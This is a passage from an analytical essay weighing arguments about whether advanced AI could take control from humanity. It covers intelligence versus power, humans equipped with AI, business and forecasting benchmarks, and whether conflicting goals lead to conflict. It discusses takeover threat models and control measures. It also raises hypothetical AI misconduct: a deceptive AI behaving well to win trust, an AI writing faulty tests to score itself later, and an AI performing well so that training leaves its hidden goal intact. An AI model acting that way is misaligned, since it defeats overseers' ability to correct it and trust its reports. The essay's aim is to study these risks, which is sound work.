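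In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky gives the example of a chess game that Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, won against thousands of people who conferred in an online forum, led by four chess masters. Kasparov was only a little better than the people he faced, but their greater numbers did not make up for the difference, presumably because human speech is a slow way to combine what many people know.

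A struggle for control would probably include both kinds of work. Spotting the flaw in an overseer's plan is like finding a chess move, but equipping an army is more like the Manhattan Project. A hundred thousand workers would be a small workforce for AI if Li and Bye are even roughly right that chips made by 2027 could do the work of hundreds of millions. Grace accepts that a large enough set of AI systems could achieve what a society can. She thinks AI systems that together amounted to slightly more than one von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but that systems amounting to a million human civilisations probably could. Her objection is therefore much stronger against the claim that one slightly superhuman AI would win than against the same claim about a large population of them on the same side.

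### Money, standing and rights

An AI could read everything people have written and still lack most of what makes a person powerful. Grace notes that a person's power varies enormously depending on whether they have a job, whether anyone listens to them, and whether they are a citizen or the president. People could decide not to give AI systems the same opportunities. Without legal rights, an AI would find it harder to trade, take part in politics or build wealth.

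She expects a moderately superhuman AI to sell its work, much as a household sells its labour instead of developing its own private technology. But the AI's owner would probably keep the money. An AI that wrote advertisements might slip in something that served its own ends, but it would not get rich that way.

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says he thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to work with you. He points out that if intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals in many domains, Donald Trump must be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. The most intelligent people are far from the most powerful if intelligence instead means skill with abstract concepts.

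His example shows a risk of defining intelligence broadly, as AISafety.info does. If intelligence includes a president's authority, then the more intelligent side wins by definition, but we can't infer from that whether an AI that excels at science and programming would have that authority.

A reader on the Dwarkesh Podcast website replied by asking whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. That is a fair point, since power can depend on many traits and still depend heavily on intelligence. Charisma is also partly a mental skill, as *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* observes, though people don't usually mean it when they talk about intelligence. An AI might therefore learn to win people's trust, but it would still need them to act on that trust by giving it a job, a budget or a vote.

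### Who gains control over time

Grace finds two different claims behind the idea that intelligence wins in the end. She states them in terms of two agents, Charlotte and David:

- (Head Start) If Charlotte has more control than David now, her share will tend to grow.
- (Catching Up) If Charlotte is more intelligent than David, her share will tend to grow even if David has more control now.

Head Start and Catching Up favour different sides in a contest between AI and humanity, though they are easy to confuse because a clever agent that already has a lot of power benefits from both. Humans begin with nearly all the control, so Head Start favours them until an AI has overtaken them. At least at first, the case for an AI victory has to rest on Catching Up, which Grace knows of no theoretical reason to believe.

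Even if Catching Up is true, it matters how fast it works. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI systems hold 1% of the world's resources and people hold 99%. If the AI systems' holdings grow 10% a year relative to people's, the two sides draw level after

ln 99 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48 years.

If the relative holdings double every year, it takes less than seven years. If the owners keep everything their AI systems earn, it never happens. So people could have decades to notice and respond, or only a few years, and much depends on whether AI systems keep what they earn. Grace herself thinks AI systems might take power in the long run, as they become more capable, if nothing else about the situation changes.

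### Do clever people end up in charge?

Grace gives several examples of how weak the link between intelligence and power can be. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected representatives are only slightly smarter than average. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. Many of the people who owe great success to their intellect are writers and comedians, who use it more to impress an audience than to make decisions. Among animals, elephants are smarter than gnats but have not defeated them in any sense.

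Some of this evidence is weak. Elephants and gnats hardly compete for anything, and income is not control. About one person in 44 has an IQ of at least 130, so there is no reason to expect them to rule the rest, especially since they have no common cause. But the earnings and the election results count against the idea that a moderate lead in intelligence reliably brings power.

Defenders of the idea reply that people are all too similar for the comparison to mean much. In MIRI's reply Yudkowsky gives a reason from genetics. Suppose that a complex mental ability needs ten parts, and that half the population has each part. Then the chance that any one person has all ten is

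(1/2)^10 = 1/1,024.

Natural selection can't favour the parts of a complex ability if they occur together too rarely, so such abilities can develop only when nearly everyone in the species has what they require. Einstein must therefore have had much the same mental machinery as everybody else, and we can't judge from his life what a brain a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than normal could do.

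Grace anticipates the reply that people are too alike and answers it with chess ratings. She puts the gap between the best and worst human players at about 2,000 Elo points. Guesses from an internet forum put the gap between an amateur and someone making random moves at anywhere from 400 to 2,800 points. On those figures, the human range is between 0.7 and 5 times as wide as the range below it. Computers also took decades to cross the human range, from amateur play in the 1950s to beating the world champion in 1997.

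Her figures do show that people can differ enormously in what they achieve. By the Elo formula, a player with a 2,000-point lead has an expected score 100,000 times the opponent's. But this also supports Yudkowsky's argument. If practice and small differences between brains can produce such a lopsided result, a mind designed quite differently might go much further. So the human evidence is a reasonable guide to what a modest lead in intelligence would bring, but is much less reliable for an enormous one.

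Patel cites the economist Garett Jones, who finds only a modest link between a person's IQ and their income but a strong one between a country's average IQ and how well it does. Jones attributes this to smarter societies saving more and cooperating better. Some of the link may run the other way, because rich countries can afford better schools and food. But if Jones is even partly right, a society full of clever AI systems could be powerful even if no single system could achieve much alone. Patel accordingly expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, rather than a single AI to outthink the world.

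### How much room there is above human level

Headroom varies greatly between tasks. Grace guesses that forks are already about 95% as good as they can be. Other tasks, perhaps including long-range weather forecasting, have little headroom because they are too hard for anyone. There is probably more headroom where speed of thought is the bottleneck, or where people use clumsy methods. People can hold only a few digits in their heads, so even before calculators existed, one could have guessed that machines would be much faster at arithmetic. Grace guesses that there is a lot of headroom in the domains that matter, but she doesn't find this obvious.

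The value of a better fork soon levels off, but success in a lawsuit or an election depends on being better than the other side. Grace therefore expects that AI could beat humans at many competitive tasks, although the AI would gain only what the humans lost. If both sides improve, the gains may cancel out, as in her example of incredible virtual prosecutors facing incredible virtual defence attorneys.

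Greater intelligence doesn't give an advantage in every competition. In noughts and crosses, even a genius can't beat a careful player. In a contest over control, greater intelligence might help a lot with some tasks, such as finding weaknesses in software, and very little with others. For example, skill at persuasion won't get an AI past a locked door if the only person with the key never speaks to it.

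### Why corporations have not already won

Grace makes the objection about corporations by restating the argument for AI risk with corporations in place of AI. Corporations pursue goals because doing so is profitable. Their goals differ slightly from humanity's, and nobody has a reliable way to give them the right ones. A company that cared only about revenue might serve people well until it had enough influence to harm them. Corporations can also do far more than any individual can. The same reasoning therefore implies that corporations will take control of the future, yet hardly anyone expects them to end humanity.

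If this parallel is sound, the original argument has a false premise or is missing a condition, though it doesn't follow that AI is safe. A defender of the argument can look for a difference between corporations and AI, and Grace mentions three: corporations consist of people, who can restrain them; they may not be smart enough to take over; and they may not be coherent enough. She objects that the argument for AI risk then has to include whichever difference matters and show that the same limit doesn't hold back AI.

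Corporations' dependence on people looks like the most important difference between them and AI systems. A board that decided to overthrow the government would need thousands of employees to go along with it, and any of them could call the police. A company also can't copy its best engineer. AI systems could escape both limits, but not while they still need people to supply their electricity and replace their chips. The law already lets corporations own property and sue, which gives them one advantage over AI.

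The East India Company, a British trading firm with its own army, did conquer much of India, and ruled it until the British government, which was stronger still, took over in 1858. Divisions among Indian rulers helped the company a great deal. Its example fits the Sides premise well, since alliances mattered at least as much as cleverness.

### The superintelligence as protagonist

In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist who writes the newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, imagines an AI a hundred times smarter than a human at every problem humans work on. He still would not worry about it. He thinks people who do are imagining an AI like the hero of a television series. Doctor Who can always think of a way out because the writers make sure there is one, but in real life even the most intelligent being may have no way out.

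Hoel illustrates this with games. The best human player could at best draw an ordinary chess game against such an AI, but Hoel thinks that even he could easily beat it if it had only its king and pawns. In StarCraft, a computer game in which players build bases and armies in real time, he thinks a 30-second head start would probably be enough for great human players to win consistently. The AI might think a hundred times faster, but the game would still run at the same speed. He then describes a game called Conquer the World, in which a lone agent has to defeat every nation on Earth, and says that no strategy can win it consistently.

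Hoel reports no matches, so his figure of 30 seconds is a guess. His general point is hard to dispute, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept something like it. In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of their book's online supplement, they say that being smarter at chess means being able to win with fewer pieces. The bigger the gap in skill, the more pieces the better player can give up. They and Hoel disagree about how much of a disadvantage superintelligence could overcome in the real world.

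Conquer the World doesn't settle that, because Hoel starts one agent with almost nothing and sets it against everybody at once. He shows that some positions are hopeless, but not that an AI would be in one of them. One reader replied that humanity is more likely to hand over control, which would put humans in the hopeless position instead. Hoel also asks how an AI could conquer the world if it can't predict next week's weather. Another reader answered that a plan may work whatever the weather.

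### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think it would be clearer to talk about capability and power instead of intelligence. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, defines power as the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, but can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. The essay also rejects the assumption that all species can be ranked on one scale, which *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* calls the linear model of intelligence.

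Narayanan and Kapoor then split the worry into two steps. First, AI systems gain more power as they become more capable, and then that power leads to a loss of human control. They accept that capability will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They say that people who fear superintelligence are pessimistic about blocking the first step, and so rely on alignment to make powerful systems behave. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from becoming powerful. Their proposals include giving each system only the access its task requires, monitoring what it does, and designing it to fail safely.

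Greater capability does not always bring greater power. In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares cite the stock market as something that outperforms almost any human in a fairly broad domain, since very few people can predict prices better than it does. Yet governments can suspend trading whenever they like. The comparison is imperfect because a market has no plan to resist them.

A system with a plan might be harder to keep out of power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to trust an AI with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. An AI that stole paperclips when sent to fetch them would not be given more responsibility. This should catch clumsy systems, but a deceptive one could behave well to gain that trust, much like Karnofsky's hostile AI, which waits until people have put it in charge. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering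 problem, and note that defenders can use AI to detect it and can examine a system's internal workings. These defences may be enough, but the distinction between capability and power does not guarantee it.

They also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The second prediction matters here because a sufficiently persuasive AI could get people to give it power. Their standard for persuasion is demanding: they give little weight to tests in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, since people often donate voluntarily. An AI that raised more money than professional fundraisers would therefore not refute them, but it would make it harder to believe that humans are already near the limit of persuasion. Their essay also explicitly leaves out military AI, which is a larger gap for anyone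 worried about open conflict.

Kapoor and Narayanan have since restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), an essay announcing a new research organisation. They call advanced AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than capability will. They call the view that superintelligence will remove such bottlenecks "technological determinism".

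They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones. When they first tested whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Taking control of a society would be a long, open-ended task, so success on easily checked tasks may overstate how close AI is to managing it. But the chasm could close, so they plan to repeat the tests with better models.

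In his 2017 reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky accepts that bottlenecks matter but expects clever agents to find ways round many of them. He imagines speeding up the brains of AI researchers a thousandfold while leaving them with ordinary computers. Progress might be only 50 times faster, because the researchers would still have to wait for their experiments. Bottlenecks would remove 95% of the speed-up, but overseers working at normal speed would still see 50 years of progress in one year.

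Physical production is another bottleneck. Persuasion's *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* gives the example of a smart machine that can design a better mousetrap but can't make it. This limit protects people only until somebody automates the factories. The limits on drug development can also be loosened. Kapoor and colleagues point out that AI may find new drugs quickly but that clinical trials still take years, and they want to make the trials faster so that patients benefit sooner. They are probably right, but reforms that let AI do more in the world can also remove some of what keeps a capable system from becoming a powerful one. That makes their call for a society that can withstand AI failures more important.

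## The case that the real opponent is humans equipped with AI

People would find it easier to keep a capable AI out of power if they had capable AI of their own. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman base their case against an AI takeover on this point in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). They grant more than many sceptics do, assuming that someone will build a system far better than today's humans in many fields and that an AI may be able to carry out strategies lasting years.

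They object that the usual argument gives this system the wrong opponent. A chess player isn't allowed to consult an engine during a game, but in a struggle for control people would use every tool they had, including AI. The Gap premise should therefore compare the hostile AI with people who have AI helpers. If the helpers are good enough, the Sides premise fails as well.

### Two hypotheses

Barak and Edelman distinguish between short-term and long-term goals. A short-term goal ends in something people can judge on its own merits, such as a won chess game, a bridge design or a piece of software. Maximising a company's value over the next decade is a long-term goal, as is taking over the world, because nobody can be confident that a strategy for either is good until someone has carried it out.

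They say that two hypotheses must both be true for people to lose control to an AI:

1. (Existence) There will be a powerful AI with long-term goals.
2. (Dominance) In several key domains, only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful.

Most writing about AI takeover defends something like Existence. Barak and Edelman think Existence isn't enough, because a hostile AI would have to beat future humans rather than today's. If Dominance is false, those humans will have AI systems that are about as good at engineering, research and computer security as the hostile one, but have no long-term plans of their own. If Dominance is true, any country or company that used only short-term AI would be at a severe disadvantage.

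A takeover probably doesn't require dominance. A hostile AI with a moderate edge might win if people had good tools but used them too late, or if the tools were not loyal. But Barak and Edelman are right that beating unaided humans is too weak a test.

### An AI chief executive against a human one

They ask readers to imagine two competing firms, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other made up entirely of AI. Since both firms have excellent AI engineers, the all-AI firm needs some other advantage, most obviously in strategy.

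An AI could contribute to strategy in two ways. As an adviser, it would simulate the effects of a decision and explain its recommendation in terms a human can check. For example, it might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share. As chief executive, it could choose a strategy whose individual steps made no sense to anyone else. Barak and Edelman compare this to a chess engine's queen sacrifice, whose only explanation may be an enormous tree of possible moves and replies. The firm's owners would have to keep trusting such a strategy blindly, because it would work only if they followed it to the end.

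Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that strategies of this sort work outside games. They also point out that answers are usually easier to check than to find. Quantum mechanics took thousands of years to discover, yet undergraduates can learn it with brains no better than those of the ancient Greeks. If good business plans are similar, a human chief executive could get most of the benefit of an AI's strategic ability by asking it for advice. The disagreement then narrows to excellent plans that nobody can explain briefly.

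They can't rule out an AI with superhuman business intuition, but they say that nothing in AI's successes so far supports the idea.

### Why looking further ahead pays less

Barak and Edelman doubt the value of inexplicable plans because complicated systems quickly become unpredictable. Their main comparison is with the weather, where large computer models beat rules of thumb by a wide margin over days and perhaps weeks. But for a particular day six months away, the best forecast is roughly the seasonal average, which anyone can look up. They expect economies and politics to behave similarly, so that beyond some point a brilliant forecaster does no better than a simple rule.

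A little arithmetic shows why extra ability buys so little in a chaotic system, where small errors grow exponentially. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the error in a forecast doubles every two days. A forecaster who measures today's conditions a thousand times more accurately gains about ten doublings, because 2^10 is 1,024, and so can see only

10 × 2 days = 20 days

further ahead. Another thousandfold improvement adds another 20 days.

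They also cite a study of people, in which economists led by Ernesto Dal Bó compared Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests across occupations.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
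| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |

About one man in five scores higher on cognitive tests than the average head of a large Swedish company. Doctors also score higher than these executives but earn a third as much. If quick processing of information were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman say, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above the mean.

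These figures are weaker evidence than they look. If a company also wants charisma, experience and good connections, it will rarely find them all in someone with a top score, so the average score of its hires will fall even if intelligence helps at every level. Barak and Edelman also don't discuss the fact that chief executives' scores rise with the size of the company, from 5.8 to 6.2 to 6.7. Running a bigger company presumably involves longer plans and more people, so by their argument intelligence should matter less there. The rise could mean that intelligence matters more in bigger companies, or only that those companies can afford cleverer people, and the data don't clearly favour either reading.

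### Replies to the argument from unpredictability

When Barak and Edelman posted the essay online, Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, replied that they had misapplied chaos theory. Long-range weather forecasts settle to an average because the weather stays within bounds. Wealth and technology aren't bounded on any scale that matters here, and economic growth has continued for a very long time without settling down. An AI might therefore do well over decades by accumulating resources and inventing things, without predicting particular events.

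Barak answered that one can split such a system into a trend and noise, and that over long periods a simple rule predicts the trend about as well as a complicated one. This is a good answer about forecasting growth, but an AI could also try to cause growth, which takes skill. Barak and Edelman's better defence is that inventing is mostly short-term work by their definition, so the human side's AI systems could do it too.

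*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that the argument from chaos would also rule out human planning. People plan successfully by finding the regular parts of the world. The important question is how much regularity they have missed, and chaos theory can't answer it.

The argument from chaos is more convincing against stories in which an AI must predict a long chain of events in advance. AI Impacts describes one in which an AI says something that slightly changes its keeper's tone of voice with the next person, and the events that follow end with the AI controlling factories. No intelligence could predict every link in that chain. But few real plans require this, because a planner can usually watch what happens and adjust. *You can't predict a game of pinball* calculates how soon a bouncing ball becomes unpredictable. A commenter on the essay made a similar point, that this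 doesn't limit a player's skill, because the player can use the flippers to hit the ball again.

Another participant in the discussion of Barak and Edelman's essay suggested that a superintelligence with no advantage in long-term strategy would look for a simple, short plan that used another advantage, such as hacking. Barak had already told Kosoy that hacking is a well-specified task, since people can catalogue weaknesses in software and check whether an attack works. By his definition, then, short-term AI can be good at hacking, and defenders can use that AI to find and repair the weaknesses first, though whether they would do so in time depends more on preparation than on intelligence.

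### Could short tasks produce long-term aims?

Barak and Edelman expected developers to train AI mainly on short tasks, because it learns too little from long ones. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and receives a reward when it succeeds. If each step has a 1% risk of a dead end, the share of attempts that survive H steps is 0.99^H. That is 37% for 100 steps but about 0.004% for 1,000, so a system trained on 1,000-step tasks would almost never receive a reward to learn from.

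They also expect a system trained on short tasks to keep short-term goals. They imagine an AI programmer that writes the tests for its own future work. It could write a faulty test that earns a low score today but gives it high scores later. They think it would not do this, because its training rewarded each task separately rather than the total score across tasks.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, was not convinced and described two ways long-term aims could still arise. In the first, a company trains an AI on results because this produces a more useful system than approving its work step by step. The AI learns to make results look better than they are, so the company checks them over longer periods. This teaches the AI to care about how things will look further and further into the future.

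The second way requires only that an AI happens to pick up some long-term goal during training. It then has a reason to do every task well, so that further training doesn't change the goal. Its behaviour would be hard to distinguish from that of an AI that cared only about the task. One participant called this speculative but plausible, and thought predictions about such details of training were likely to be wrong in either direction.

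If Christiano is right, people may not be able to rely on AI helpers that have no plans of their own. Dominance could still be false, but its being false would be less reassuring.

### How long a task AI can finish

Barak and Edelman wrote in 2022 that reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. That is no longer true. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes recent gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, since a computer can check the answers in both.

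METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes skilled people. METR's original chart showed the time horizons of leading models doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America. In the November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. At a doubling every four months, going from one-hour tasks to tasks that fill a working year of 2,000 hours would take

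log₂ 2,000 ≈ 11 doublings,

or about 44 months.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of ten hours could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

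AI agents do worse on everyday work than on METR's original tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. By METR's definition, that puts the agents' time horizon on this work at no more than a few hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes that forecasts based on benchmarks badly overestimate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening. He is right that AI performs worse in practice, but the success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, so progress there is not slow.

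Even a perfect measurement of time horizons would not quite test Barak and Edelman's claim, because a time horizon measures how much work a task contains, and their claim concerns how far ahead someone must look when making a decision. A programming job may take a week even if anyone can check the result the afternoon it is finished. A chief executive can decide in an hour to enter a new market and not find out for five years whether that was wise.

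METR's tests of judgment come closer. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it.

AI is therefore strongest where Barak and Edelman predicted, at tasks with checkable results. It will remain weaker at strategy if the reason is that the distant future is unpredictable for everyone, but better training could remove the limit if the reason is that developers find judgment hard to reward in training. The improvement at designing evaluations hints at the second explanation, at least for that task.

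### AI systems that run a business

There are now some rough real-world versions of the thought experiment about chief executives. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the AI model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's staff learned from how close it came to success and from its odd failures.

In a second phase, Anthropic gave the shopkeeper an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to set goals and approve strategies. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, the shop became profitable. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but the new executive's results were mixed overall. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the project has since led to AI-run stores and cafes. An AI can evidently keep a small business going,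 but selling snacks to colleagues involves little of the strategy that Barak and Edelman had in mind.

Simulations allow longer and harder trials. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) had each AI model run a fictional software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. The model set prices, bought advertising, funded research and negotiated with large clients. It had to infer how satisfied customers were and what they would pay from sales records and social media. Customers' tastes drifted, and competitors kept improving.

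Only three models, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, ended their best runs with more cash than they started with, and none of the three profited consistently. Many others went bankrupt. Claude Opus 4.8 explored widely, built up cash reserves and then became passive, and at one point it lost all its customers. No model matched a simple program that followed fixed rules.

In *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026), eight companies competed in the same simulated market, again for 500 days. An average score above zero means a company ended up worth more than it was at the start.

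| Chief executive | Average score (thousand dollars) | Bankruptcies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 116.9 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.4 | 0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 8.0 | 0% |
| Fixed rules | −47.3 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −114.5 | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −119.8 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −159.3 | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −314.4 | 12.5% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −434.9 | 37.5% |

No model beat the rules in June and three did in September, but at least part of that difference comes from the tests rather than from progress in the models, because GPT-5.6 Sol lost to the rules in the first test and beat them in the second. The rules in CEO Arena also had an advantage, because Yan and colleagues chose them after trying out policies in 75 simulated markets.

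A few fixed rules can beat most advanced models over 500 days, which is what Barak and Edelman would expect if simple methods catch up with sophisticated ones over long periods. But the best models clearly beat the rules in CEO Arena, so sophistication can still help over that length of time. Both tests compare the models with a program, whereas Barak and Edelman's argument requires a comparison with a human executive who has AI advisers.

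A model that did well didn't always hurt its competitors. To measure each model's effect, Yan and colleagues replaced it with the fixed rules in the same company. The company's seven rivals together did $221,000 worse against GPT-5.6 Sol than against the rules. Against GPT-6 Astra, they did $350,000 better, apparently because they cut their spending by more than they lost in sales.

### Forecasting against experts

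Forecasting tests the claim about unpredictability more directly. Researchers usually grade forecasts by the Brier score, which is the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about politics, finance and other subjects, superforecasters scored 0.096 and the general public about 0.121, according to *Foresight Arena* (2026). Leading language models scored close to the public.

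Systems built around such models do better. In 2023, GPT-4's forecasts were not significantly better than answering 50% to every question. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) combined several AI forecasts, using an AI supervisor that looked up information to settle disagreements. The system's performance on ForecastBench was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a projection that language models would match superforecasters around late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

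Models' forecasting skill also varies by subject. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2025) found that giving models recent news improved their forecasts in some areas and worsened them in others. The forecasts got worse partly because the models gave too much weight to rumours and the latest events.

So far AI has matched the best human forecasters, but nobody has shown it surpassing them by a wide margin, as engines did in chess. This is consistent with a limit on how well anyone can forecast, but also with steady improvement that has only just reached the expert level. The next few years should help show which explanation is right. If AI scores level off near those of superforecasters, Barak and Edelman's case gets much stronger, and if they keep improving, it gets weaker. Even then, the questions that matter most in a struggle over control are vague and concern distant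 events, and it is unclear whether skill at well-specified questions carries over to them.

### What the human adds to the team

Chess has the longest history of humans and computers playing together. After losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted "advanced chess", in which each side is a human with a chess program. He hoped, as Verdict puts it, to combine human creativity with the machine's brute force. This worked for a while, and Barak and Edelman note that such teams consistently beat engines playing alone in the 1990s and 2000s. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament that included grandmasters with engines.

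They know of no major tournament of this kind since AlphaZero and the jump in engine strength that followed, presumably because the human would be superfluous. The ratings explain why. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, gives the highest human rating ever as 2882 and those of the best engines as above 3600. Engines earn their ratings mostly against each other, so the comparison is rough, but a gap of 718 points gives the human an expected score of

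1 / (1 + 10^(718/400)) ≈ 0.016,

or fewer than two points in a hundred games. A person that far behind who overrules the engine will nearly always make the move worse.

A 2024 review by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found a similar pattern in 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination beat people alone but did worse than the better of the two alone. Teams tended to gain when the human was the stronger partner and to lose when the AI was. They also did better at creating things than at making decisions, which is a problem for a defence that depends on human decision-makers.

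In forecasting, where neither humans nor AI are far ahead, combining the two still helps. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) cites a study in which people's forecasts became 23% more accurate with help from a language model. Alur and colleagues found that their system was less accurate than heavily traded prediction markets, but that combining its forecasts with market prices added information the prices lacked.

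The same seems true of AI research today. OpenAI describes humans as central to its work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that people there still supply direction and judgment, and often have to correct serious mistakes in work that looked finished. People will contribute less if these mistakes become rarer or harder for them to spot.

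Barak and Edelman's argument can hold even if the human can no longer improve on the AI's strategy, because a chief executive does more than choose moves. In chess the rules define winning, but in a company or a country somebody has to choose the aim. People also hold the legal authority and own the computers, and others may be more willing to do business with a firm run by a human.

This case requires that the human can refuse bad advice. A chief executive who approves whatever the AI adviser suggests, because checking takes too long or the reasoning is too hard to follow, has little real control, and competition may push firms to work this way. If AI advisers get as far ahead of people in strategy as engines are in chess, the human's approval will add little to the quality of the plan. The outcome would then depend on whether the AI systems working for people could match the one working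 against them.

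## The case that conflicting goals need not lead to a fight to the finish

Even if an AI working against people is more capable than any AI working for them, and would probably win a fight, it might choose not to start one. Wars are risky and destroy things that both sides want, which is why most quarrels between people, companies and countries end in some other way. A fight to the finish happens only if the AI wants control enough to accept those risks and losses, and the two sides fail to agree on any deal that both would prefer to fighting.

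### Whether a takeover is worth the trouble

One of Grace's goals is good romance. Ruling the universe would probably help with that if she could do it without effort, but it is "super duper duper expensive and hard", so she spends very little time on it. Taking over the world would be an absurd way to pursue almost any human goal. People who expect AI to be different must think a takeover would be far easier for an AI, which might be better able to destroy humanity and survive afterwards. Grace agrees that it would probably be easier, but doubts it would be so much easier that a takeover would become the obvious plan.

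Grace calls this a quantitative question. Suppose an AI expects to achieve a fraction s of its goal by ordinary means, all of it if a takeover succeeds, and none if the takeover fails. Even if the attempt uses no resources, it makes sense only if the chance of success is greater than s. In one of her examples, AI systems try to maximise Amazon's market share. If a system could get 80% of the way by selling things, a takeover attempt would make sense only with a better than 80% chance of success. An AI that wanted to turn the whole solar system into paperclips would get almost nowhere by ordinary means, so even a poor chance might be enough.

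Much therefore depends on how demanding the AI's goals are. Grace points out that a chess player who mainly wants to win the current game would be foolish to raise money for lessons while the clock is running. She also doubts that AI systems will pursue their goals single-mindedly. A perfect "utility maximiser" always does whatever scores best on one fixed measure, but the calculations are too hard for any physical system. A real AI could run a business well without searching for strange new ways to make it profitable. Grace expects many buyers to prefer such a system, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules.

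One of Grace's readers replied that competition will favour more single-minded systems, because an AI that tries to be the best possible investor will earn more than one that imitates a human investor. The reader may be right about investing, where a small advantage brings a large reward. Her argument also gets weaker as a takeover becomes more likely to succeed. If an AI had the decisive advantage that Carlsmith discusses, even a fairly modest goal might give it reason to take over.

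### Could a superintelligence think better of its goal?

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the usual argument for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. In the first premise, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, the word means general intelligence, which covers everything human minds can do. In the second, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, it means only instrumental intelligence, or skill at getting whatever one wants. Müller and Cannon argue that an AI that surpassed people at everything would also surpass them at ethics. They think it would see that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong, and would change its goal.

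The mathematician Olle Häggström defends the argument in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He accepts that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, but points out that it would need some standard to judge them by. While it is still deciding, its only standard is its current goal. A paperclip maximiser that wondered whether to protect ecosystems instead would ask which choice led to more paperclips, and would usually keep its original goal. It could understand a moral argument without being moved by it. So Häggström thinks instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises.

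This seems right for an AI that already has one clear final goal. It is less certain for the looser systems that Grace describes, which may have no single standard to apply. Häggström notes that people often try out different aims in life because they don't know what they ultimately want, and an AI could be in the same position. He also leaves open whether there are objective moral truths.

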